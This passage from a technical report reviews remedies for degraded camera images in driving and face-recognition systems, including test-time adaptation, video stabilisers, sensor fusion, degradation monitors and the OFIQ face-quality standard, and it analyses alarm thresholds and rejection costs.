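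Every model improved on synthetic corruptions, by 0.041 on average. The average gain in real conditions was only 0.009, and GCNet accounted for three-quarters of it. Mask2Former had the largest synthetic gain but became slightly worse on ACDC, where its night score fell from 0.255 to 0.237. Yang and colleagues correctly describe the ACDC results as an improvement for most models, but two of the four gains were only 0.001.

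ACDC has no separate tests of noise, blur or compression, so the method may still help with a noisy camera. But these results give little reason to expect it to make driving safer in bad weather. All six models also lost some accuracy on clean images, a trade-off noted in the paper.

Object detectors gained less. YOLOv8s rose from 25.5% to 27.0% mAP on corrupted photographs and fell from 46.1% to 45.0% on clean ones.

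### Larger models and modern training

A newer model may bring a bigger improvement than any of these additions. In the same study, a modern training recipe with stronger image alterations and better optimisation cut ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 66.5% and raised its clean accuracy to 80.7%. ConvNeXt-base, a larger and newer network also trained with a modern recipe, had a mean corruption error of 53.6%. Developers should therefore try a current model with current training first, then check whether a special method still helps.

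Large pretrained models can leave little room for improvement. SAM 3, for example, lost little performance on corrupted aerial images. *Instant Video Models* (Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues, 2025) added a corruption remedy to Depth Anything v2, a depth model trained on a very large image collection. The model already handled impulse noise and JPEG compression reasonably well, and the remedy slightly increased its depth error under both.

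Larger models need more memory and computing time, which a car or a small camera may not have. If a larger model takes an extra tenth of a second per frame, a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres further before it can react. A larger model also cannot recover a pedestrian hidden behind a water drop or a number plate lost to saturation.

### Adaptation during use

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is working, using new images without labels. The simplest version updates the averages that many networks use to standardise their internal values:

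standardised value = (value − average) / standard deviation

Suppose a feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on clean images, so a strong response of 18 normalizes to 2. In fog the average falls to 6 and the standard deviation to 2, so an equally unusual response is only 10. Normalizing that response with the clean-image statistics gives 0, the same as an average response, but the fog statistics give 2 again.

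Other methods, such as Tent, also adjust some of the network's weights to make its predictions more confident. Yang and colleagues compared eight adaptation methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, and accuracy ranged from 31.5% to 42.2%. Adding Suppress and Diversify raised each result by 0.4 to 3.2 points, so the choice of adaptation method mattered more than this addition.

A model adapted with Tent can drift because Tent increases confidence whether or not the predictions are correct. If the model labels a distant pedestrian as road with 60% confidence, Tent can raise that to 90%, and each wrong update makes the next one more likely. Unusual scenes, such as several minutes spent behind a white lorry, can also skew the averages the model uses for normalisation. When the road clears, the model may perform worse than before it adapted.

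Drift also makes assessment difficult, because a fleet whose vehicles adapt separately soon contains thousands of untested models. Developers can limit the risk by changing only a few parameters and regularly returning to the original model. To check for drift, they can test the model on clean video, then foggy video, then the same clean video again; the two clean scores should match.

Adaptation is poorly suited to face search. The gallery contains embeddings from the original model, and an adapted model may produce a different embedding for the same face. The operator would then have to recompute every embedding in the gallery and set a new threshold.

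### Stabilising a model with earlier frames

Video gives a system another source of information, since an object hidden by noise in one frame may be clear in the previous one. Dutson and colleagues added small modules called stabilisers to existing image models without retraining the models themselves. A stabiliser blends each internal value with its own previous output:

new output = β × current value + (1 − β) × previous output

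Suppose β is 0.2 and a value has been steady at 10. A burst of noise that raises it to 30 for one frame produces an output of only 14. But if a pedestrian steps out and the value rises to 30 and stays there, the output takes 11 frames to cover 90% of the difference, or more than a third of a second at 30 frames per second. The full method therefore uses a small control network to choose β for each value, so the output can smooth noise and still follow real changes.

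To balance accuracy against stability, training adds a penalty, with weight λ, for changes between successive outputs. The researchers proved that the correct outputs remain the best solution when λ is below 0.5. For clips of eight frames, a λ above 7 makes it best to repeat the first output for every frame. When they set λ to 8 in image-enhancement and denoising tests, the outputs froze. The proof does not cover the error measure they used for segmentation, although they kept λ at 0.4 there.

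They tested DeepLabv3+ on street video from a game engine, with these results:

| Corruption | mIoU without stabilisers | mIoU with stabilisers |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.051 | 0.399 |
| Missing patches | 0.060 | 0.405 |
| JPEG compression | 0.109 | 0.337 |
| Missing frames | 0.369 | 0.406 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.377 | 0.403 |

Before the team added stabilisers, the model scored 0.406 on clean video, so in most rows the stabilisers recovered nearly all the loss. However, the team trained a separate set of stabilisers for each corruption and tested it on that same corruption, while the original model had trained only on clean video. The table therefore shows how well stabilisers handle a corruption they were trained on, but is not evidence that they will handle a new one.

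Ordinary retraining may explain part of such gains. In a denoising test with simulated rain, retraining the original model gave better images (32.2 decibels) than adding stabilisers to a frozen one (28.6 decibels). Stabilisers gave steadier video, and combining them with retraining worked best.

Two faults together can also cause problems. Dutson and colleagues combined stabilisers trained separately for noise and compression, again for denoising. Image quality was 28.4 decibels when compression came before the noise, but only 25.3 when the noise came first. The harder case is the realistic one, because noise comes first in a real camera. Earlier frames also wouldn't help much with mud that has covered the same part of the lens for an hour.

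### Rebuilding the view from several cameras

*RESBev* uses the past differently. It predicts the current road map from the previous one and the car's movement, then adds whatever in the current images fits that prediction. The model was trained on fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two kinds of adversarial attack, then tested on snow, noise, darkness, failed cameras and a third kind of attack, none of which it had seen.

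The table shows the average IoU for vehicles over these five unseen corruptions.

| Driving model | Clean images | Corrupted | Corrupted, with RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 0.330 | 0.092 | 0.288 |
| SimpleBEV | 0.557 | 0.160 | 0.331 |
| GaussianLSS | 0.428 | 0.140 | 0.317 |
| BEVFormer | 0.467 | 0.246 | 0.395 |

The gains on unseen faults are large and almost the same as those on the corruptions used in training. But some of the unseen faults closely resemble the ones used in training. Darkness and excess brightness both multiply every pixel by a number, below 1 for darkness and above 1 for brightness, and lost frames and failed cameras both remove the current view from some cameras. The darkness test also adds no noise, so it is easier than real night images.

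With RESBev, SimpleBEV's score was almost the same when four of the six cameras had failed as when one had. This suggests that most of the map came from the prediction rather than the current images. In a separate test on corruptions seen in training, the prediction alone gave SimpleBEV an IoU of 0.301, and adding the current images raised it only to 0.328.

A prediction can keep a known car on the map but will miss one that pulls out of a side street. The average IoU may not show these misses because most vehicles were already visible a moment earlier. Before relying on RESBev, an assessor should separately score vehicles that first appear during the corruption.

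Speed is another obstacle. Adding RESBev to BEVFormer slowed it from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second and raised memory use from 8.4 to 9.8 gigabytes. At 2.4 frames per second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 12.5 metres between results.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

All the remedies so far depend on some useful light reaching a camera. Radar and lidar emit their own signals. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures distance well in the dark, though fog and spray scatter its light. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much more easily, and it measures speed directly. But it gives a coarser picture, and a stopped car can be hard to tell from a sign or bridge.

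The strongest argument for adding other types of sensor is that they fail for different reasons than cameras do, so a single cause is less likely to make them all fail. Suppose a camera misses 60% of stopped cars in thick fog, and a radar misses 20% in any weather. If their misses are independent and the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, it misses 12% in fog. Two such cameras would miss 36% if their misses were independent, and more if the fog tends to make both miss the same cars.

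Soiling also degrades cameras much more than other sensors, according to *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022). *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes an industrial laser scanner that still detects nearby objects with sawdust stuck to its window. The survey suggests using such a scanner as a last safeguard when dirt has made almost all the other sensors fail.

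Supporters of camera-only cars reply that roads are built for human eyes, and that cameras can read signs, brake lights and lane markings. Using only one kind of sensor also makes a car cheaper and simpler to calibrate. Extra sensors bring extra false alarms, so a second sensor helps only if the system combines the readings well. If the camera in the example causes 50 needless stops per million kilometres and the radar 200, braking when either detects an obstacle could cause 250. Braking only when both detect one would avoid nearly all of those stops, but the car would then miss 68% of stopped cars in fog, more than with the camera alone.

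*RESBev* corrupted only the camera images, using snow, noise, darkness or failed cameras. On the nuScenes detection score, the camera-only BEVFormer fell from 51.8 to 29.2 on average, a loss of 44%. BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, fell from 70.9 to 52.6, a loss of 26%, although its lidar data was intact. Lidar clearly helped, but BEVFusion still relied heavily on the corrupted images. Training it with some camera images missing might reduce that dependence.

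A camera-only design is easier to defend when a driver supervises the car and gets a reliable early warning. The Tesla investigation concerns this warning function. A driverless car can also stop when its view is obscured, but it has to recognise the problem in time. If it must keep moving in fog or dust, the case for radar is much stronger, because software cannot recover an obstacle that left no trace in the image.

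Extra sensors help less with face recognition. Radar can show that someone is at a door but not who it is. Requiring several matchers to agree can reduce wrong identifications, but they all work from the same pixels. A closer camera and better lighting are usually more useful.

### Matching remedies to faults

Where possible, the tests below compare the system with and without the remedy on the same recordings. Each test should also include clean images, to show how much the remedy worsens performance when there is no corruption.

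| Fault | Remedy to try | Test that would show it working |
|---|---|---|
| Glare and sudden changes in light | Exposure control trained on detection | Drive through tunnels with both controllers side by side; count objects missed in the first second after the exit |
| Mud or ice on the lens | Warm-water spray | Measure recall before the dirt, with it, and in every frame for ten seconds after the wash |
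| Low light | Raw-data detector or retuned ISP | Process the same night-time raw frames both ways; compare recall at each distance |
| Sensor noise | Modern training with altered images | Add realistic noise to raw data, using a noise type kept out of training |
| Motion blur | Shorter exposure with more light | Film the same movement at several exposure times; compare missed objects |
| Heavy compression | Higher data rate, or training on the recorder's own output | Run the same clips at each data rate and compare them with the uncompressed originals |
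| Missing frames | Video stabilisers | Remove 1, 3 and 10 frames; measure the delay in detecting a pedestrian who has just appeared |
| One failed camera out of several | Prediction from earlier frames, as in RESBev | Black out one camera; count the vehicles that first appear in its view |
| Thick fog | Radar and a lower speed limit | Approach stationary cars in real fog; count misses and needless braking |
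| Gradual changes in season or site | Adaptation with regular resets | Run clean, foggy and then the same clean video; the clean score must return to its starting value |
| Small or blurred face | Closer camera, longer lens or better lighting | Search for enrolled and unenrolled volunteers before and after the change; compare misses and wrong names |

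## Detecting degraded images during operation

Every remedy stops working under some conditions, so a system also needs a degradation monitor to detect, during operation, when its images are no longer good enough. The candidate that requires the least extra computation is the confidence score that a detector already attaches to each bounding box.

### Why a model's own confidence is a poor warning

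A detector gives a confidence score only for the objects it reports. If fog completely hides a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, the detector returns the same empty list as it would if no one were there, so there is no low score to indicate the miss.

A detector's average confidence can rise as the image gets worse. Suppose a detector finds four cars on a clear day, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, an average of 0.65. Fog hides the two distant cars, which scored 0.5 and 0.4, and lowers the other scores to 0.8 and 0.7. The average is now 0.75, although the detector misses half the cars.

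In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how well a detector's confidence warns of corrupted images. They corrupted photographs from the COCO dataset at five severity levels and calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a random corrupted image gets a higher warning score than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best confidence-based warning scored 0.78 at the strongest level but only 0.53 at the mildest. With the threshold set so that 5% of clean images caused false alarms, it missed 90% of corrupted images at the mildest level and 53% at the strongest.

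### Checks on the signal and image quality scores

The simplest monitors check the camera signal without interpreting the scene. At 10 frames a second, a new frame should arrive every 100 milliseconds with a new timestamp and different pixel values. Software can also count saturated pixels and detect when the exposure time has reached its maximum. These checks require little computation and catch faults, such as repeated frames, that a monitor examining one image at a time will miss. But the scene can easily cause errors, since a white lorry filling the view can look much like fog.

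Image quality scores estimate how good a picture looks without a clean copy for comparison. In the test by Becker and colleagues, six such scores had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 at the mildest corruption level and 0.60 to 0.73 at the strongest. One likely reason is that developers design the scores to match human opinion, and people's ratings of clean photographs also vary widely.

### How a degradation manifold works

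A third kind of monitor measures how much an image differs from clean ones. General methods for detecting unfamiliar images do this, but they often respond to unusual content rather than image quality. They may flag a clear picture of an unusual street and miss a blurred picture of an ordinary one.

Becker and colleagues therefore trained a monitor to respond to damage regardless of the image's content. The monitor condenses features from several layers of an object detector into an embedding. During training, the software applies the same random sequence of corruptions, such as blur followed by compression, to two different photographs. It then moves their embeddings closer together and pushes apart the embeddings of images with different damage. It also crops and enlarges the middle of each damaged image and treats the result as a separate kind of damage, which trains the monitor to detect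 small losses of detail.

The result is what they call a degradation manifold, an arrangement in which images with similar damage lie close together whatever they show. The average embedding of clean images, μ, serves as the reference point. For a new image with embedding z, both scaled to a length of 1, the warning score is

S = 1 − (z₁μ₁ + z₂μ₂ + ...)

If embeddings had only two numbers and μ were (1, 0), an image at (0.96, 0.28) would score 0.04 and one at (0.60, 0.80) would score 0.40. A threshold of 0.10 would flag only the second. The developer uses clean images to set a threshold that gives a chosen false alarm rate, and may have to reset it for a different camera.

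The monitor runs beside the detector as a separate branch, which added 0.67 milliseconds per image. When the team trained one network for both jobs, detection got worse, because the monitor has to respond to image damage that should not affect the detector.

### How well it flagged bad images

The team built versions of the monitor for YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector. The main test used 19 ImageNet-C-style corruptions, which only partly overlapped with those used in training. The table compares the YOLOv10 version with other monitors. "Missed" is the share of corrupted images that a monitor fails to flag at a 5% false-alarm rate on clean images.

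| Monitor | AUROC, mildest | AUROC, strongest | Missed, mildest | Missed, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation manifold | 0.886 | 0.971 | 26% | 9% |
| ARNIQA, distance from clean images | 0.736 | 0.857 | 56% | 37% |
| ARNIQA, quality score | 0.521 | 0.602 | 93% | 87% |
| Detector confidence | 0.529 | 0.777 | 90% | 53% |

ARNIQA is a network that scores image quality, but comparing its internal features for an image with those for clean images gave a much better warning than the score did. The confidence row comes from an older detector, RetinaNet, so the comparison is not exact. But a standard measure of unfamiliarity applied to YOLOv10's own features missed 80% of the mildest corruptions and 57% of the strongest.

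The other three versions of the manifold scored between 0.84 and 0.88 at the mildest level and about 0.96 to 0.97 at the strongest.

Noise, blur and JPEG compression were easy to detect, with AUROCs above 0.99 at every level. Most of the misses at the mildest level probably came from a few other corruptions, such as brightness and spatter (simulated splashes on the lens), which both scored 0.55. Spatter is more worrying because drops on the lens did so much damage in the panoptic segmentation test. In a second set of 24 corruptions, the AUROC for darkening stayed close to 0.5 until the strongest level.

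All four detectors' mAP fell steadily and in a similar pattern as severity rose, but the size of the fall varied widely between corruptions. Across the second set, Becker and colleagues compared the AUROC with YOLOv10's relative loss of mAP. The rank correlation was 0.85, so corruptions that were easier to flag generally did more harm. The ordinary correlation was only 0.41, because the AUROC soon gets close to 1 while the harm keeps growing.

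The warning score of a single image is no better a measure of harm. The average score rose at every severity level for only 5 of the 19 corruptions, and for Gaussian noise it mostly fell. A car should therefore not set its speed in proportion to this score.

Real weather was much harder to detect than synthetic corruption. The table gives the AUROC for separating clear-weather images from bad-weather ones in three driving datasets.

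| Real condition | Trained without synthetic weather | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow, Seeing Through Fog | 0.689 | 0.719 |
| Dense fog, Seeing Through Fog | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| Heavy rain, Seeing Through Fog | 0.788 | 0.867 |
| Heavy rain, BDD100K | 0.650 | 0.885 |
| Light snow, DSERT-RoLL | 0.513 | 0.810 |
| Light rain, DSERT-RoLL | 0.603 | 0.776 |

Adding synthetic weather to the training data improved detection in every case. However, when a clear image was compared with one taken in heavy snow, the clear image still got the higher warning score more than a quarter of the time. The heavy-rain test was also easier because the team removed images in which the rain was hard to see. The method is promising for monitoring noise, blur and compression, but it needs separate testing for weather and dirt.

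### Predicting the error itself

A monitor that predicts the task's error can deal with both degraded images that don't harm the task and clean images that cause errors. Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, describe earlier versions of this idea, some of which trained a second network to predict from an image whether a vision system would succeed or fail on it. One such network used still images and motion to predict obstacle-detection failures on a drone. These methods needed labelled failures collected before the robot went into use.

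Introspective perception lets the robot collect the labels itself. It treats each estimate as the true value plus an error, and trains a network to predict the likely size of that error from the raw image. To find past errors, the robot looks for measurements that should agree but don't. Suppose its stereo cameras put a wall 4.0 metres away, and a more reliable sensor then measures 4.6 metres from the same spot. The robot stores the image with an error of 0.6 metres. After many such cases, the network may learn that reflections on a polished floor lead to large errors.

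Rabiee and Biswas applied this method to stereo depth estimation and to software that maps a robot's surroundings while tracking its position. They report that it predicted errors accurately and significantly reduced errors in the robot's estimates. A robot can also use the predictions to choose a safer route, or to ask a person for help only when it needs to.

The labels are only as accurate as the measurements used to produce them. If fog makes both sensors wrong in the same way, the robot will record no error and learn that foggy images are safe. The network also has little basis for predicting a fault that is missing from its training data, such as the first crack in a lens.

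Disagreement between sensors or models can also serve as a direct warning. If radar tracks a stopped object for half a second and the camera system detects nothing there, at least one of them is wrong. Comparing several models that use the same camera is a weaker check because the camera's faults affect them all, and running five models takes about five times as much computation as running one. Face recognition systems can use a version of this check by comparing the results of several matchers.

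No single kind of monitor covers every fault. A sensible minimum for a car combines signal checks for frozen and missing frames, a learned monitor for gradual damage, and a comparison with another type of sensor.

### Quality scores for face images

Face recognition has a formal standard for judging image quality, ISO/IEC 29794-5. ISO/IEC (2025) published the current edition on 16 April 2025, replacing a technical report from 2010. The standard defines a unified quality score from 0 to 100, where a higher score should predict that an image is more useful for recognition. It also defines separate measures for properties of the capture, including sharpness, exposure and compression damage, and of the person, such as head pose and whether the eyes are open. Operators can use these measures to identify what to fix, which they can't do from the unified score alone.

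Version 1.0.0 of OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality), the standard's reference software, came out in November 2024. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration* reports that version 1.1.0 followed in October 2025, and that one developer advises against versions older than 1.0.2 because of errors. The latest release appears to be 1.1.1, which another quality-testing tool had adopted by February 2026, according to Biometix's *Releases*. Version 2 may arrive in 2027 with better exposure measures and a check for motion blur. Until then, operators who capture images of people walking should test for motion blur separately.

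The standard covers photographs for identity documents, enrolment in a gallery, and probes for immediate recognition, mainly where the person consents or the image capture is authorised. A still from a shop camera is very different from any of these. The standard also sets no threshold for acceptable quality. eu-LISA's *OFIQ*, an FAQ from the EU agency that maintains the software, says the right threshold depends on the system and its use. A separate technical report, still in preparation, will recommend some thresholds.

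Testers judge a quality score by discarding the images it rates worst and measuring how far the error rate falls. Suppose 20 of 1,000 same-person comparisons fail, a false non-match rate of 2%. If the tester discards the 100 comparisons with the worst-rated images, and 12 of those were failures, 8 failures remain in 900 comparisons, or about 0.9%. A score no better than chance would remove about 2 failures and leave the rate at about 2%.

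Experts disagree about how well OFIQ does on this test. Christoph Busch, a biometrics researcher, says it predicts low similarity scores better than any other algorithm in NIST's comparison. The US Department of Homeland Security study of commercial matchers found that filtering images by OFIQ's score did not substantially reduce errors, and that retaking the photograph sometimes helped little. Busch replied that the study's dataset and choice of matchers make it less relevant to OFIQ's users. Both findings can be true, since a matcher that rarely fails leaves few errors to predict. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) describes this as a wider pattern in tests by NIST, the department and the UN refugee agency.

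Phillips, Beveridge and Givens found in *FRVT 2006 Quo Vidas Face Quality* that the density of edges in a face image could change the estimated chance of a successful match from about 0.15 to 0.85, but the effect varied with the algorithm and the setting. An operator should set the threshold by testing its own matcher and cameras, and repeat the test when either changes. Even if OFIQ is a poor filter for a given matcher, it may help to choose the best frame from a video, a use the American researchers also suggested.

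### What rejection costs, and who bears it

Rejecting weak results loses some correct ones even when images are good. In Grother (2021), the best algorithm searching a gallery of 1.6 million people failed to rank the right person first in 0.17% of searches. When the result also had to exceed a threshold that kept the false positive identification rate at 0.3%, the miss rate rose to 0.50%. In 100,000 searches for enrolled people, the threshold would withhold about 330 correct names.

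When probes are poor, rejecting them loses more right names but also prevents more wrong ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches with 14 × 14 pixel faces, all ten matchers had to agree. If 100 of the people are enrolled, refusing to search would lose about 32 right names and avoid 15 wrong ones. If only 10 are enrolled, it would lose about 3 right names and avoid about 16 wrong ones.

Rejecting low-quality face images can affect some groups more than others, depending on which measure the operator uses. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compares OFIQ scores by age, gender and skin tone across four collections of faces. The unified score and most of the separate measures showed no clear differences, but images of people with darker skin scored lower on dynamic range and average brightness. An operator who rejects images on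 either of these measures could turn away more people with dark skin, even when their photographs are well lit.

The result for the unified score is reassuring but incomplete, because Kabbani and colleagues compared whole distributions of scores, whereas a threshold acts only on the lowest ones. If a threshold rejected 2% of one group and 4% of another, the two distributions would look almost identical on a chart, yet one group would be rejected twice as often. The comparison covered only people aged 20 to 80, so it provides no evidence about children.

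eu-LISA acknowledges that the exposure measures vary between groups and plans new ones for version 2. *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) proposes measuring exposure on the white of the eye instead of the skin. That may work for a passport portrait, but a face with 10 pixels between the pupils has too little visible white to measure.

Other traits can matter. Sirotin (2021) links height to camera distance and head pose, and glasses to whether the eyes are visible. A fixed camera could therefore reject very tall or short people more often. Moving the camera is a better remedy than lowering the threshold.

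A group whose images are rejected more often faces more delays at an automatic gate but is better protected from false matches in a police search. Testers should therefore report rejection rates for each group.

### Balancing false alarms against delay

A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame gives 36 false alarms an hour. A driver would soon learn to ignore them. Requiring five flagged frames in a row removes nearly all of these false alarms if errors are independent between frames, since the chance of five false flags together is 0.001⁵, or one in 10¹⁵.

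But false flags, like missed detections, tend to come in runs, because the low sun or white lorry that caused one is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose that after one false flag, the next frame has an 80% chance of another. The 36 flagged frames then form about 7 runs an hour, and 41% of them last at least five frames, which leaves about 3 false alarms an hour.

| False alarm rate per frame | Flagged frames per hour | Five in a row, independent | Five in a row, with runs |
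|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36 | Almost never | About 3 an hour |
| 5% | 1,800 | About one in 90 hours | About 150 an hour |

The lower row uses the 5% rate at which Becker and colleagues reported missed images. That threshold is reasonable for comparing monitors but probably far too loose for a car. A monitor with a stricter threshold will miss more degraded images than they reported.

Waiting for five flagged frames in a row takes at least half a second, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres. If the monitor has an independent 80% chance of flagging each degraded frame, it needs 10.3 frames on average to get five in a row, and the car travels about 31 metres. Requiring only four of the last five frames to be flagged is a useful compromise, because it would raise the alarm within the first five frames of fog in 74% of cases, compared with 33% for five in a row.

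### What the system should do after an alarm

The response should match how much the system can still see and how much time remains.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Near objects are still visible | Faster traffic behind |
| Hand over | An attentive driver can see the road | The driver has too little time |
| Stop | Nobody can take over, or the cameras are almost blind | A collision from behind |
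| Request another image | The person is present, or the video has other frames | The new image may be no better |
| Return no candidate | The probe is too poor to single anyone out | A lost lead |

A car can begin with the response that does the least harm if the alarm is false. Slowing down at the first sign of fog adds a few seconds to the trip, so a sensitive threshold can trigger it. The car has to start early, because slowing gently from 30 to 15 metres per second, losing 2 metres per second every second, takes 7.5 seconds and about 170 metres.

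Handing over control is riskier because it depends on warning a person in time, and that person may not be watching, which is the central problem in the Tesla investigation. A driverless car should stop only as a last resort, and should leave the traffic lane to do so if its remaining sensors can find a safe place. In thick fog, other drivers may not see a stationary car.

When the monitor recognises the type of damage, the system can try a specific remedy, such as washing the lens or switching to a model trained for low light. The car should keep its speed low until the monitor has accepted several seconds of images, so that it does not speed up and brake again at every gap in the fog.

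If an image fails the quality check in a face search, the software should return "no candidate" with the reason, and keep a record. Otherwise an officer may enlarge or sharpen the image until it passes. It is better to look for a clearer frame in the original recording.

### Testing the monitor

A monitor needs its own test, using video that starts clean and begins to degrade at a known moment. The assessor records when task performance falls below its acceptance limit and when the alarm sounds. The time between the two is the detection delay. The test should include both sudden faults, such as a splash, and slow ones, such as dirt that builds up over an hour, because a monitor that compares each frame with recent ones may never detect a slow change.

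An alarm that comes too late to help should count as a miss. In the earlier example, a car needs 75 metres to brake from 30 metres per second, and its driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. If a stopped car is 180 metres ahead when fog reaches the camera, the driver must start braking within 105 metres, or 3.5 seconds. A detection delay of 0.5 seconds leaves the driver 3 seconds to react, which is enough. A delay of 1.3 seconds leaves only 2.2 seconds, so the driver will hit the stopped car. The assessor should therefore report the slowest alarms as well as the average, and measure reaction times with drivers who are not expecting a warning.

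Tests of a monitor should weigh missed degradations by their effect on the task as well as by their severity. The most dangerous outcome is a detector failure that triggers no alarm, whereas an alarm during mild blur that the detector handles well is only a nuisance. The tests should also include empty roads, where there are no detections to reveal a problem, and some faults that the monitor's developers have not seen.

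Measuring false alarms requires long recordings of ordinary driving, including tunnels, low sun and night. If 30 hours pass without a false alarm, the assessor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10 hours. For a face system, the equivalent test is to run both enrolled and unenrolled volunteers through the quality check and count how many correct identifications it blocks and how many wrong ones it prevents at each threshold.
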